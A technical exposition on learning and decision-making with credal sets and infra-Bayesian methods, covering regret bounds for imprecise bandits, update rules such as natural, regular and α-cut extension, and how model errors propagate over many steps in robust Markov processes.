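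But a learner considers many hypotheses, and the regret bound depends on S, the smallest sine over all hypotheses and actions. In the three-outcome example, suppose s can be anything from 0 to 1. The sine is 1 at s = 0 and s/(1 + s) for s above 0. It is positive for every s, but it approaches 0 as s approaches 0 from above, so the sines have no positive lower bound. If the agent knows that s is at least 0.02, then S is 0.0196. A positive lower bound also exists if every credal set in the class contains a distribution that gives each outcome at least some fixed probability m > 0.

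### Regret in imprecise linear bandits

In Kosoy's *imprecise linear bandits*, a hypothesis gives linear equations for each action, or "arm". These depend linearly on unknown parameters, and nature may use any distribution whose average outcome satisfies the equations.

For example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. The residents of one district drive to either the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is an unknown constant, but the split between the two depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. The credal set contains every distribution with the right expected total. The sine is 1, because moving any distance past the point where everyone goes to the beach makes the number of cinema trips negative by that same distance.

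The hypotheses have to be equations, so the running example's interval [0.3, 0.6] doesn't qualify. With only two outcomes, an equation either fixes the success probability or leaves it unrestricted. Kosoy reports that simple hypotheses in the form of an inequality on expected reward often had poor regret bounds. *Affine* credal sets, which contain every distribution that satisfies some linear equations, are easier to learn. In a forum post about the thesis, *linear infra bayesian bandits*, Kosoy calls this a surprising feature with no analogue in classical learning theory.

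Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of hypotheses that are consistent with the data so far. It finds the one with the highest maximin value and repeats that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome can narrow the set substantially. It then discards the inconsistent hypotheses and starts again. Apart from constants and logarithms, the expected regret after T rounds is at most

R × (1/S) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √T + Z² × C

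where Z is the dimension of the parameter space, W is the number of equations for each arm, and C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward.

The factor 1/S comes from the inequality for the sine. After n repetitions of an arm, random variation in the average outcome is of order 1/√n, so the agent may be unable to tell whether the average satisfies the optimistic hypothesis's equations or misses them by that amount. If the average misses them by e, the nearest outcome that the hypothesis allows may be as far as (1/S + 1) × e away, and the reward may fall short of the promised value in proportion to that distance. When S = 0.0196, 1/S + 1 is 52, compared with 2 when S = 1. The bound on regret is then 26 times as large, and bringing the bound on regret per round down to the same level takes 676 times as many rounds.

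A small sine doesn't always make learning this slow. Suppose the agent expects p1 to be at least 0.5, but nature uses (0.4, 0, 0.6). The equation is off by only 0.002, so an algorithm that allows for random variation of 1/√n in every direction needs about 250,000 rounds to detect the mismatch. An agent that counts how often outcome 1 occurs would detect it within a few hundred rounds.

In the thesis, Kosoy proves lower bounds for particular classes that rule out any power-law regret bound that leaves out S, so the dependence on S isn't just a weakness of the algorithm or its proof. Other lower bounds do the same for R. These results don't show that regret must grow exactly like 1/S, and according to the published paper, a significant gap remains between the exponents in the upper and lower bounds.

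### What R measures

R is a generalised *condition number*. In numerical analysis, the condition number of a linear system measures how much an error in the data can grow in the solution. R compares how strongly the equations respond to outcomes under different arms and hypotheses. When each arm has one equation, written with all its terms on the left side, the equation's size is the largest absolute value of the left side over the possible outcomes. R is then the largest size divided by the smallest, over all arms and hypotheses.

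Multiplying an equation by a constant changes its size but not its solutions, so one can rescale the hypotheses and arms to make R as small as possible. Sometimes this doesn't help much. Suppose that under one hypothesis the equation has size 1 for arm 1 and 100 for arm 2, and under another the sizes are reversed. Any rescaling that brings two of these numbers closer moves others apart, and R can't be less than 100.

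In the three-outcome example, the equation has size 1 + s/2, so rescaling makes R equal to 1 for every s. R therefore doesn't reflect the problem near s = 0, which is why the regret bound also needs the sine.

In Kosoy's medical example, a doctor chooses dosages each month for a patient who may have any of three symptoms. The probabilities of two symptoms depend on five unknown parameters, and the third symptom is unpredictable. Both quantities are moderate here: S is 1 and R is at most 12. The parameter space has ten dimensions because the linear form needs two for each unknown parameter.

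### A better bound with the same two factors

Appel and Kosoy later applied E2D and their prediction-market estimator to the same kind of problem, with finitely many actions and observations. They proved that, for ε below about 0.135,

dec_ε ≤ 16 × (1/sine + 1) × R × √(WZ) × ε × ln(1/ε)

where "sine" stands for S. The number of hypotheses in a cover of the class, with distances in Hellinger distance, is at most

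( 4 × (1/sine + 1) × R × Z / ε² + 1 )^Z

The resulting regret, apart from constants and logarithms, is

Z × (1/sine + 1) × R × √(WT)

so the dependence on the number of parameters improves from Z² to Z, as in classical linear bandits. The factors 1/sine + 1, R and √W remain.

The cover contributes to this result only through its logarithm. For Z = 2, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, reducing the sine from 1 to 0.0196 makes the bound on the cover 676 times as large, but the logarithm of that bound rises only from 24 to 30.5. The same reduction makes the bound on dec_ε 26 times as large. So in this analysis a small sine adds little to the estimation error, and almost all of its effect is on the reward that the agent may lose while a hypothesis still looks plausible.

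The bound on the cover can also be far too pessimistic. It becomes infinite as the sine approaches 0, but for small positive values of s, all the sets in the three-outcome example are close to the half-edge from (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (1, 0, 0). Because a cover only has to list the sets, one hypothesis can stand for all of these, and a second can represent s = 0, where the set changes abruptly.

It is unknown whether the regret has to depend on W, and Kosoy also leaves open how to extend the results to infradistributions that aren't crisp.

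### Sets known through a few lower expectations

A description can also be exact but incomplete. Suppose an agent knows the true set's lower expectations for a finite list of functions, perhaps because experts supplied them or because storing the whole set would take too much memory. Many credal sets may fit the list. The largest contains every distribution that gives each function an expected value at least as high as its listed lower expectation. The lower expectation of this largest set is called the *natural extension* of the list.

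Using this largest set is safe, but it may be far too pessimistic. Škulj (2018), in *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions*, works out how much so. Let M be the largest set, C another set that fits the list, and h the agent's utility. For each listed function f, some member of C must give f exactly its listed value. This member lies on the face of M where f has that value, so C can't guarantee more than the highest expected utility on the face. As this is true for every face,

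E_C[h] ≤ min over listed f of [ max of E_P[h] over P on the face of f ]

For any given h, some compatible set reaches this limit. To construct it, take the distribution with the highest expected utility on each face and form all mixtures of these distributions.

For example, suppose there are three outcomes and the agent knows only that the lowest probability of each is 0. The largest compatible set is the triangle of all distributions, so a bet that pays 1 unless outcome 1 occurs has a guarantee of 0. The three faces are the triangle's edges, and each includes a distribution under which outcome 1 never occurs, so the upper limit on the guarantee is 1. The true set could reach this limit, because it could be the edge between outcomes 2 and 3, where the lowest probability of each outcome is still 0 but the bet is certain to pay. If the agent also learns that the highest probability of each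 outcome is 1, the error disappears, because the true set must contain all three corners.

The segment and the parallelogram from the earlier example are another case. The parallelogram is the largest set with the given event bounds, and its guarantee for utilities of 1, 0 and 2/3 is 0.467. The formula shows that no set with the same event bounds has a guarantee above 0.533 for these utilities, and the segment's guarantee is exactly 0.533.

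Škulj also bounds the error for all utilities at once, relative to each utility's Euclidean length. For each corner of the largest set, the calculation finds the face whose farthest corner is closest to it, counting only utilities whose lowest expected value is at the original corner. The paper presents the result as the exact maximum error, but it is only an upper bound, because the derivation swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum, which can raise the value. For the parallelogram, it gives 0.122, while the true maximum is 0.093, the Euclidean distance from either of the other two corners to the segment.

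The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of outcomes. In Škulj's tests on randomly generated event bounds, the largest sets had about 6 corners on average for three outcomes and 2,745 for seven, and the average number of distances to compute rose from 12 to nearly 587,000. An agent that cares about only one utility can instead use the formula for that utility, which takes one linear optimisation for each listed function and one more for the guarantee over the largest set.

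## Does closeness survive updating on evidence?

When an agent updates its credal set on evidence, a small error in the original set can become a large error in the updated set, even if the agent updates correctly.

This can happen even with single distributions. Suppose X can be 1, 2 or 3, and two distributions both give X = 2 a probability of 0.99. The first gives the remaining 0.01 to X = 1 and the second gives it to X = 3, so the total variation distance between them is 0.01. If the agent learns that X isn't 2, the first distribution puts all its probability on 1 and the second puts all of it on 3, so the distance rises to 1.

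The error grows this much because the evidence was improbable. Let L be 1 if the observed event occurs and 0 otherwise, let f be a utility with values in [0, 1], and let v be the expected value of f under Q after conditioning on the event. Then E_Q[L(f − v)] = 0, so

E_P[f | event] − v = ( E_P[L(f − v)] − E_Q[L(f − v)] ) / P(event)

The function L(f − v) has a range of at most 1, so the numerator is at most the total variation distance between P and Q. Conditioning therefore multiplies that distance by at most 1/P(event), which is 100 in the example. For credal sets, the factor is at most 1 divided by the lowest probability that any member of the true set assigns to the event. If that lowest probability is zero, the factor has no upper limit.

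### Natural and regular extension

If every member of a credal set C gives the event a positive probability, the agent can condition each member by Bayes' rule and use the results as its new set. The updated guarantee of f is then the number μ that solves

E_C[L(f − μ)] = 0

De Cooman and Zaffalon explain this equation, the *generalised Bayes rule*, in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*. It concerns a deal in which the agent buys f at the price μ only if the event occurs. The updated guarantee is the value of μ at which this deal has a guarantee of zero.

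Bayes' rule can't condition a distribution on an event to which it gives zero probability. Two standard methods handle sets that contain such a distribution. If the event's lowest probability across the set is zero, *natural extension* replaces the whole set with the set of all distributions over the outcomes in the event, so the agent knows only that the event occurred. *Regular extension* drops the members that give the event zero probability and conditions the others. It uses the set of all distributions over those outcomes only if no member gives the event a positive probability.

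The rules differ only when the event's lowest probability is zero and its highest is positive. Natural extension then gives the most cautious updated guarantees consistent with the original ones, just as the construction of the same name in the previous section gives the most cautious set that fits a list. But natural extension can make learning impossible, and de Cooman and Zaffalon point out that one of the most successful models with sets of priors uses regular extension for this reason.

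### A jump in the updated guarantee

In an example from Cattaneo, an agent knows only that the expectation of X is at least x. It then observes that X isn't 2 and has to work out the lowest expected value X could now have.

If x is above 2, both rules give x. The worst member of the set gives X = 2 probability 0 and has expectation x, so the observation doesn't change that expectation. If x is below 2, both rules give 1, because the set contains a distribution that gives X = 1 probability 2 − x and X = 2 the rest. At x = 2, regular extension gives 2 and natural extension gives 1.

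Cattaneo (2013) shows in *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods* that changing x moves the original set by at most the same amount in total variation, since a small shift of probability towards X = 3 is enough to raise the expectation. The sets for x = 1.99 and x = 2.01 are 0.01 apart. After the observation, the first guarantees an expected value of at least 1 and the second at least 2.01. Cattaneo uses these two values to argue that sets of distributions aren't automatically more robust than single distributions. If both sets are reasonable descriptions of what the agent knows, the agent's conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice between them.

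The generalised Bayes rule explains the jump. Let f = X. As the price μ rises from 1 to 2, the guarantee of the deal stays between 0.01 and 0.02 for x = 2.01, and between −0.01 and 0 for x = 1.99. The two curves are never more than 0.02 apart in this range, but both are nearly flat, so a small vertical shift moves the zero crossing from μ = 1 to μ = 2.01. For x = 2, the guarantee is zero at every price from 1 to 2. Natural extension gives the lowest of these prices, and regular extension gives the highest.

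Cattaneo's theorem shows that continuity can fail only when the lowest probability of the evidence is zero. For any event that contains at least two outcomes but not all of them, both rules are continuous on the credal sets that give the event a positive lowest probability, using the Hausdorff distance based on total variation. Neither is continuous on the larger class where only the highest probability has to be positive. Bayesian updating of a single distribution is continuous wherever it is defined, because the lowest and highest probabilities are the same, although it can be very sensitive when the evidence is improbable.

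Even if the evidence has positive probability, that probability may be too small to keep updated beliefs close. De Cooman and Zaffalon describe a medical test that is always right. Of the patients, 99% are healthy and test negative, and 1% are ill and test positive, but some results go missing. If an agent assumes that every result goes missing with probability 0.0005, it learns nothing from a missing result and believes that the patient is healthy with probability 0.99. If the true rate for each kind of result could instead be anything from 0 to 0.001, the true set is only 0.0005 from the agent's distribution, but it includes the case where only positive results go missing. After a missing result, the true probability that the patient is healthy can then be anything from 0 to 1. If both rates were between 0.0005 and 0.001, it would be between 0.980 and 0.995.

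### Ten noisy trials

A second example uses a common statistical model in which the chance of success is unknown but the same in every trial. An agent has seen reports of seven successes in the first nine of ten trials and wants to predict whether the last will succeed. To express near-ignorance, the agent uses a family of priors over the chance of success, one for each mean t between 0 and 1. Each prior counts as much as one extra trial, so if the reports are reliable, the predicted probability of success is (7 + t)/10. The lowest such probability is therefore 0.7.

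If each report has any positive chance of being wrong, even one in a million, regular extension lowers this probability from 0.7 to 0.

To see why, suppose the error rate is 1%. If success were impossible, the seven reported successes would all be errors, which has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³. A prior with a very small mean t gives seven real successes a probability of about t/7. Once t is below about 2.5 × 10⁻¹², errors are the more likely explanation, and as t falls further, the predicted probability of success goes to 0. The family contains such priors because t can be arbitrarily close to 0. When the reports are perfect, the successes cannot be errors, so the predicted probability of success rises to 0.7 even under these extreme priors.

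The theorem covers this case. If reports are perfect, t can be arbitrarily small, so the lowest probability of the evidence is zero. Reporting errors make that probability positive, so conditioning is continuous, but the bound on how much conditioning can multiply an error in the set is nearly 3 trillion.

Cattaneo took the example from *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009), which proves a more general result. Suppose the probability of the evidence varies continuously with the unknown chances and is always positive. Then any continuous function of the chances that is completely uncertain under the set of priors remains completely uncertain after updating. In the paper's own example, if a test has positive rates of both false positives and false negatives, however small, the agent learns nothing about whether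 the next patient is ill, no matter how many people the agent tests.

Piatti and colleagues conclude that near-ignorance is not a workable starting point for most real problems, since almost every observation can be mistaken. If an agent instead required t to be at least 0.01, the lowest probability of success with a 1% error rate would be about 0.7 again. But the agent would be claiming to know, before any trial, that the next one has at least a 1% chance of success. Whether an error rate is small enough to ignore depends on how weak the prior beliefs are, so a statistician used to single priors can easily misjudge which errors are safe to ignore.

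### Discarding what the evidence nearly refutes

Cattaneo's alternative keeps the weak prior and changes the update rule. The *α-cut rule* finds the highest probability that any member of the set gives to the event, discards every member that gives it less than α times that probability, and conditions the rest on the event. The agent chooses α between 0 and 1. Regular extension discards only the members that give the event probability zero, whereas the α-cut rule also discards those that give it a positive probability below the threshold. Cattaneo proves that for any fixed α, the rule is continuous on all credal sets in which at least one member gives the event positive probability.

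In the example with X, some member of the set always gives the event a probability of 1, so the agent keeps the members that give it at least α. The updated guarantee for X is then

- x, if x is at least 2,
- 2 − (2 − x)/α, if x is between 2 − α and 2, and
- 1, if x is at most 2 − α.

Cattaneo prints 0 in the last case, but the middle formula gives 1 at x = 2 − α, and X is never less than 1. A ramp with slope 1/α replaces the jump. With α = 0.5, the guarantee for x = 1.99 is 1.98. A smaller α discards less but makes the ramp steeper, and the rule approaches regular extension as α goes to 0.

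With α = 0.01, the lowest probability of success in the tenth trial is 0.701 for perfect reports, 0.704 for an error rate of 1%, and 0.727 for 10%. The rule also lets an agent who starts with the set of all possible biases learn about Halpern's coin. After 7 heads in 9 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is between 0.29 and 0.99. After 700 heads in 900 tosses, it is between 0.73 and 0.82. Regular extension would leave it between 0 and 1 in both cases.

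The rule has two drawbacks. The first is a loss of coherence, where the guarantees before and after the observation may be inconsistent with each other. For example, let x = 1.99 and α = 0.5, and suppose the agent can buy X for 1.98, with the deal cancelled if X = 2. Under the distribution that gives X = 1 a probability of 0.01, the agent loses 0.0098 on average. It would refuse this deal in advance, but once it has seen that X isn't 2, it calculates that X is worth at least 1.98. Natural and regular extension never lose coherence in this way, but they have the jump. According to Cattaneo, coherence is incompatible both with continuous updating and with learning from a prior set that contains every distribution.

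The second drawback is that the result can depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.3 or 0.6, the agent's set contains all mixtures of these two possibilities, and α is 0.8. The agent sees one head and one tail, then computes the range of probabilities for heads on the third toss.

| How the agent updates | Probability of heads on the third toss |
|---|---|
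| Head first, then tail | 0.489 to 0.6 |
| Tail first, then head | 0.338 to 0.45 |
| Both tosses at once | 0.3 to 0.6 |

The first two ranges don't overlap. After a head, the agent discards the mixtures that favour 0.3 and can't recover them when a tail follows. An agent offered a certain payment of 0.47 or a bet that pays 1 on heads would take the bet in the first case and the payment in the second.

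*Continuous updating rules for imprecise probabilities* (Cattaneo, 2013) outlines a remedy in which the agent keeps a number for each distribution that records how well it has predicted the evidence so far. At each step, the agent multiplies this number by the probability the distribution gave to the new evidence, and it applies the cut only when it needs a guarantee. This update is also continuous, but the agent has to store more than a credal set, as an infra-Bayesian agent does when it keeps the total weight of each a-measure.

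### The infra-Bayesian update

An infra-Bayesian agent also keeps track of the utility at stake in the cases that the evidence rules out. Its update uses two functions. The likelihood L(y), between 0 and 1, is the probability that outcome y produces the evidence, so it is 1 or 0 if the evidence is a sharp event. The *off-event utility* g(y) is what the agent would have received if y had occurred without producing the evidence. For an infradistribution h, the updated value of f is

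[ h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g) ] / p

where

p = h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)

The function Lf + (1 − L)g is the overall utility, which is f where the evidence occurs and g where it doesn't. Subtracting h((1 − L)g) and dividing by p normalises the result. For a single distribution, g cancels out and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule.

For a credal set, g affects the answer. If g is a constant c between 0 and 1, then

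p = (1 − c) × lowest probability of the evidence + c × highest probability of the evidence

When c = 0, p is the lowest probability, which must be positive in Cattaneo's theorem. For any c above 0, p is positive whenever the highest probability is.

A bound on the error follows from a short calculation. Let h be the true infradistribution and h′ the learned one, and let f and g take values in [0, 1]. Suppose that h and h′ differ by at most ε on the three functions in the formula. Write N/p for the true updated value and N′/p′ for the learned one, and assume that p′ is also positive, which is certain if ε is less than p/2. Then

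N/p − N′/p′ = (N − N′)/p + (N′/p′) × (p′ − p)/p

N and N′ differ by at most 2ε, and so do p and p′. Because h′ is monotone, N′/p′ is between 0 and 1. The updated values therefore differ by at most

4ε/p

Combining the three differences before bounding them improves this bound to 2ε/p. For credal sets, ε is at most the Hausdorff distance based on total variation, whatever the form of L.

Under the infra-KR distance, this argument gives a rate only if L is Lipschitz. The Lipschitz constant of Lf + (1 − L)g is at most that of L plus the larger of those of f and g. If K is the larger of this sum and 1, then ε is at most K times the infra-KR distance. If L, f and g are only continuous, the updated value still converges as long as p is positive, but there is no rate.

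A sharp event has a Lipschitz likelihood only if there is a gap between the outcomes inside it and those outside. Suppose the outcome is a number and the agent observes that it is above 0. One distribution puts half its probability on 0.001 and half on 1, and another puts half on −0.001 and half on 1. They are 0.001 apart in KR distance. After the observation, the probability of 1 is a half under the first and 1 under the second, even though the observation had probability at least a half under both. If the agent instead observes a response from a sensor whose chance of responding rises linearly from 0 at −0.1 to 1 at 0.1, the updated expectations of max(0, outcome) are 0.665 and 0.669.

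Under the earlier distance, histories that first differ at step n are 2^(−n) apart. Any two histories that differ within the first n observations are therefore at least 2^(−n) apart, so an event that depends only on those observations has a likelihood with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2ⁿ. This limit is over 1,000 after ten observations, so the bound on the distance after updating is informative only if the original sets were very close.

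### The same example with an off-event utility

The agent in the earlier example knows only that the expectation of X is at least x, and then observes that X isn't 2. Let f be 1 if X = 3 and 0 if X = 1.

With g = 1, the agent would have received the best possible utility if X had been 2. The utility of the whole situation is then 0 if X = 1 and 1 otherwise. The worst-case distribution gives X = 1 its highest possible probability, (3 − x)/2, so the guarantee is (x − 1)/2. The formula subtracts 0 and p is 1, so the updated value is also (x − 1)/2 for every x, and it passes smoothly through 0.5 at x = 2.

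With g = 0, X = 2 is as bad for the agent as losing the bet, so the worst distribution makes the evidence as unlikely as possible. If x is above 2, it gives X = 3 a probability of x − 2 and X = 2 the rest. Both the numerator and p are x − 2, so the updated value is 1. If x is 2 or less, X can be 2 with certainty, so both are zero and the update is undefined. Nothing the agent does after the observation can then affect its guarantee.

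| Updated value of f | x = 1.9 | x = 1.99 | x = 2 | x = 2.01 | x = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extension | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.505 | 0.55 |
| Regular extension | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.55 |
| α-cut, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.55 |
| Infra-Bayesian, g = 1 | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.55 |
| Infra-Bayesian, g = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Infra-Bayesian, g = 0 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | 1 | 1 |

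The values for g = 1 are also the limit of the α-cut rule as α approaches 1. Cattaneo notes that for a certain class of credal sets over finitely many outcomes, this limit is Dempster's rule of conditioning, an older method.

Setting the off-event utility to 1 also removes the jump in the noisy trials. With perfect reports, the updated value of a bet that pays 1 if the tenth trial succeeds is about 0.76, and p is about 0.085. If one report in 10,000 is wrong, the prior set moves by at most 0.001 in total variation, so the updated value changes by at most 0.05.

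But a value of 0.76 doesn't mean that every remaining prior gives success a probability of at least 0.76. Because g is part of the agent's decision problem, the numbers in the table aren't estimates of the same quantity. If an agent would really have received 0 but sets g to 1 only to make the update continuous, it may choose actions that its original guarantees don't support.

### Choosing the whole policy in advance

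An agent can avoid dividing by p if it chooses a policy before it sees any evidence. The policy specifies an action for each possible observation, so it has an ordinary guarantee over the original credal set, and the bounds for a fixed action apply. If utility has a range of 1, a set error of 0.01 changes the guarantee of any policy by at most 0.01, however improbable some of the observations are. The action taken after seeing some evidence may do badly under a distribution that makes that evidence very unlikely, but this has little effect on the policy's expected utility.

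Suppose the agent gets 1 if X = 2 and otherwise chooses between the bet f and a certain 0.4. Judged in advance, the policy of betting guarantees (x − 1)/2 and the policy of taking the payment guarantees 0.4. The planner therefore bets both at x = 1.99, where betting guarantees 0.495, and at x = 2.01, where it guarantees 0.505. An agent that waits for the evidence and uses regular extension also bets at x = 2.01, but at x = 1.99 its updated guarantee for the bet drops to 0, so it takes the payment. This lowers its guarantee, judged in advance, from 0.495 to 0.4.

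The infra-Bayesian update gives the planner's choice if g is the utility the policy earns when the evidence doesn't occur. An error of 4ε/p in an updated value is then an error of at most 4ε in the value of the whole policy.

The drawback is that the guarantee covers the average over all observations and may fail badly after a particular one. At x = 1.99, the true distribution may assign probability 0.01 to X = 1 and 0.99 to X = 2. The planner then earns 0.99 on average, well above its guarantee of 0.495, but it loses every bet it makes. Someone who depends on the agent only when X isn't 2 would be better off with the certain 0.4.

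The planner also has to know what is at stake in situations that never arise, and remember it for as long as its choices depend on it. There may also be far too many policies to compare. A planner that chooses between two actions after ten binary observations has 1,024 possible histories and about 10³⁰⁸ policies. Updating lets it consider only the history that occurred, but it still needs the right g, which depends on what the policy would have done after every other history.

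## Do small errors stay small over many steps?

An agent that plans in advance needs a credal set over whole histories, but it usually learns what can happen one step at a time. If each one-step set is slightly wrong, the errors may add up over a long history, or the early ones may die out.

### Changing the policy

In the sequential case, a hypothesis assigns each policy a credal set over histories, which are sequences of actions and observations. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of introductory posts, builds such hypotheses from a set of environments. An environment gives the probabilities of the next observation after any history and action, so a policy and an environment determine one distribution over histories. The credal set for a policy is the closed convex hull of the distributions it forms with all the environments in the set.

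Let γ be a number below 1. Two histories are γ^t apart if they first differ at step t, and two policies are γ^t apart if t is the first step at which they could act differently. The posts prove that the credal set then depends continuously on the policy. If two policies agree until step t, then in any one environment they give the same probabilities to everything that happens before step t. A 1-Lipschitz function varies by at most γ^t among histories that agree until step t, so its expected values under the two policies differ by at most γ^t. Every distribution in one credal set is therefore within γ^t of the distribution in the other that comes from the same environment or mixture of environments. With γ = 0.9, policies that agree for 50 steps have credal sets within about 0.005 of each other in Hausdorff distance based on KR distance.

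The proof relies on the fact that an environment responds only to what the agent has done, not to what it would do later. Appel and Kosoy also allow hypotheses in which a predictor responds to the policy itself. They call the map from policies to sets a *belief function*, and they require it to be continuous in Hausdorff distance. (They first cut off the a-measures with very large weight or b, because upper completion sends these in different directions for different policies.)

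Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem in every round, and the predictor fills the closed box only if the agent will not take the open box in the next 100 rounds. This setup satisfies the condition, because changing the policy in round 1,000,000 affects nothing before about round 999,900. The condition fails if the predictor fills the closed box only when the agent will never take the open box, because changing the policy to take the open box in any later round empties the closed box in round 1.

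If a guarantee does not vary continuously with the policy, there may be no best policy. Suppose a predictor gives the agent a reward of 1 − 1/n in the first round if the agent will first press a button in round n. Pressing later always increases the reward, but an agent that will never press gets nothing, so no policy is best. With finitely many actions and observations, the policies form a compact space, so a continuous guarantee has a maximum.

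Continuity in the policy is a property of a single hypothesis, so it doesn't limit how far apart two hypotheses are. For example, a hypothesis that gives an action a success probability of 0.3 in every round is continuous in the policy, and so is one that gives it 0.35. An agent whose hypothesis is slightly wrong needs continuity in the hypothesis.

### How one-step errors add up

In a robust Markov decision process, nature can choose a new member of the credal set at every step, which can make the worst case worse. Suppose the agent attempts the action with success probability in [0.3, 0.6] twice and receives a reward of 1 if both attempts have the same result. If the probability must stay the same, the agent receives the reward with probability at least 0.5. If nature can choose again for the second attempt, it uses 0.6 for the first, then 0.3 after a success or 0.6 after a failure. The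 agent then receives the reward with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34.

Let rewards lie in [0, 1], and let utility be the normalised discounted sum

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

which also lies in [0, 1]. For a fixed policy, let v(s) be the guarantee from state s, and let T(s) be the true credal set for the next state. Then

v(s) = (1 − γ) r(s) + γ E_T(s)[v]

The learned sets T′(s) give another guarantee, v′, by the same equation. Subtracting one equation from the other, and then subtracting and adding γ E_T(s)[v′], gives

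v′(s) − v(s) = γ ( E_T′(s)[v′] − E_T(s)[v′] ) + γ ( E_T(s)[v′] − E_T(s)[v] )

If every learned set is within ε of the true one in Hausdorff distance based on total variation, the first bracket is at most ε. The second is at most e, the largest difference between v and v′ in any state. The same holds with v and v′ exchanged, so e is at most γε + γe, and therefore

e ≤ εγ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the guarantee can be wrong by about 0.1, because discounting gives the agent an effective horizon of about 100 steps and the bound allows an error of 0.001 at each step. The same bound holds for the maximin value, because taking the best action in each state can't increase the largest difference. As with a single decision, the bound on how much the agent overstates its guarantee depends only on the distance from the true sets to the learned ones.

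The recursion starts from the one-step sets, so it never divides by the probability of a rare history. Rare states are still a problem when the agent collects data. A state that it visits once in 1,000 steps provides few observations, but the bound requires an accurate set there too.

For single distributions, this kind of result is called the *simulation lemma*. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits it to Kearns and Singh and states a version that averages the one-step errors over the states and actions the policy visits in the learned model. Similarly, for credal sets, the overstatement is at most a discounted sum of the errors in the states the agent visits when every transition follows the worst-case distribution in the true set. Errors in states it never reaches this way don't add to this bound.

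The bound εγ/(1 − γ) can exceed 1, which is more than any guarantee could be wrong by. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a tight bound for single distributions that grows more slowly than in proportion to the error. One can derive a similar bound for credal sets by running the true and learned processes side by side. Whenever nature picks a distribution from a true set, let it pick the nearest one from the learned set for the other process. While the two histories agree, one can draw their next states so that they differ with probability at most ε. The histories therefore still agree after t steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^t. Rewards are equal until the histories part and differ by at most 1 afterwards, so the error is at most

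εγ / (1 − γ + εγ)

The following example reaches this limit. A machine earns 1 per step while it works. At each step it breaks permanently with probability ε, but the agent believes that it never breaks.

| One-step error ε, with γ = 0.99 | Simple bound | Error for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.91 |

The sharper bound also limits the Hausdorff distance, based on KR distance, between the credal sets over histories, because histories that first differ at step t are only γ^t apart. The sets can be much further apart in total variation: with ε = 0.001, their distance can reach 0.63 after 1,000 steps and approach 1 as the number of steps grows.

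*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness results that a better analysis won't remove the dependence on the horizon, and that improvements have to come from how the model is trained. However, the example used to show tightness is a machine that never recovers, and many real systems do recover.

### Small displacements that grow

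If the one-step sets are close only in KR distance, the true and learned processes may reach states that are near each other but not equal. The dynamics can then push these states further apart. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* handles this by requiring the discount rate to exceed the rate at which nearby states can separate. The worst-case value is then Lipschitz in the state, with constant

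sensitivity of the cost to the state / (discount rate − separation rate)

A gap between two states may grow exponentially at the separation rate, while the weight on future costs falls exponentially at the discount rate. Adding up the effect over all future times gives the formula. With a sensitivity of 1 and a discount rate of 0.05, the constant is 20 if states don't separate and 100 if they separate at a rate of 0.04, but the formula gives no finite bound if they separate at a rate of 0.05.

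The paper's bound on the effect of a wrong ambiguity set is proportional to this constant. For two Wasserstein balls, the error in the set is at most the difference between their radii plus the distance between their centres.

*Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems with Markov Risk Measures* (2022) proves a similar result for coherent risk measures, which are worst-case expected losses over a set of distributions. If the sets and the costs are Lipschitz in an unknown parameter, the optimal value is also Lipschitz under some further conditions, and the paper gives explicit bounds. If they are only continuous, the optimal value is continuous too, but the result gives no rate.

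### When early errors die out

In an *imprecise Markov chain*, each state has a credal set for the next state, and the agent takes no actions. Škulj studies how errors in these sets affect the credal set for the state many steps later. The effect depends on the *weak coefficient of ergodicity* ρ, the largest Hausdorff distance, in total variation, between the one-step sets of any two states. If ρ is 0.6, each step reduces the distance between any two credal sets for the current state to at most 0.6 times what it was.

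Let E₀ be the error in the initial set and D the largest error in any one-step set. After n steps, the error is at most

ρⁿE₀ + D(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρⁿ⁻¹)

Each step adds a new error of at most D, and every later step multiplies it by ρ. If ρ is below 1, the total never exceeds the larger of E₀ and D/(1 − ρ), and in the long run it is at most D/(1 − ρ).

In Škulj's numerical example, there are three states, E₀ is 0.0248, D is 0.05 and ρ is 0.6.

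| Steps | Bound on the error | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.089 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.103 | 0.043 |
| Long run | 0.125 | 0.047 |

Adding up the errors would give a bound above 1 after 20 steps. The estimates in the last column use only the highest and lowest probability of each state, so the actual errors may be larger.

Some chains need several steps before different starting points begin to lead to similar sets. If ρ is 1 over one step but ρ_r < 1 over r steps, the long-run error is at most rD/(1 − ρ_r).

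The same effect reduces the error in a discounted guarantee. If a policy produces a chain with coefficient ρ, the value of the next state, judged from two different current states, differs by at most ρ times the range of v. The range of v is therefore at most (1 − γ)/(1 − γρ). Using this range in the earlier derivation, in place of 1, gives

e ≤ εγ/(1 − γρ)

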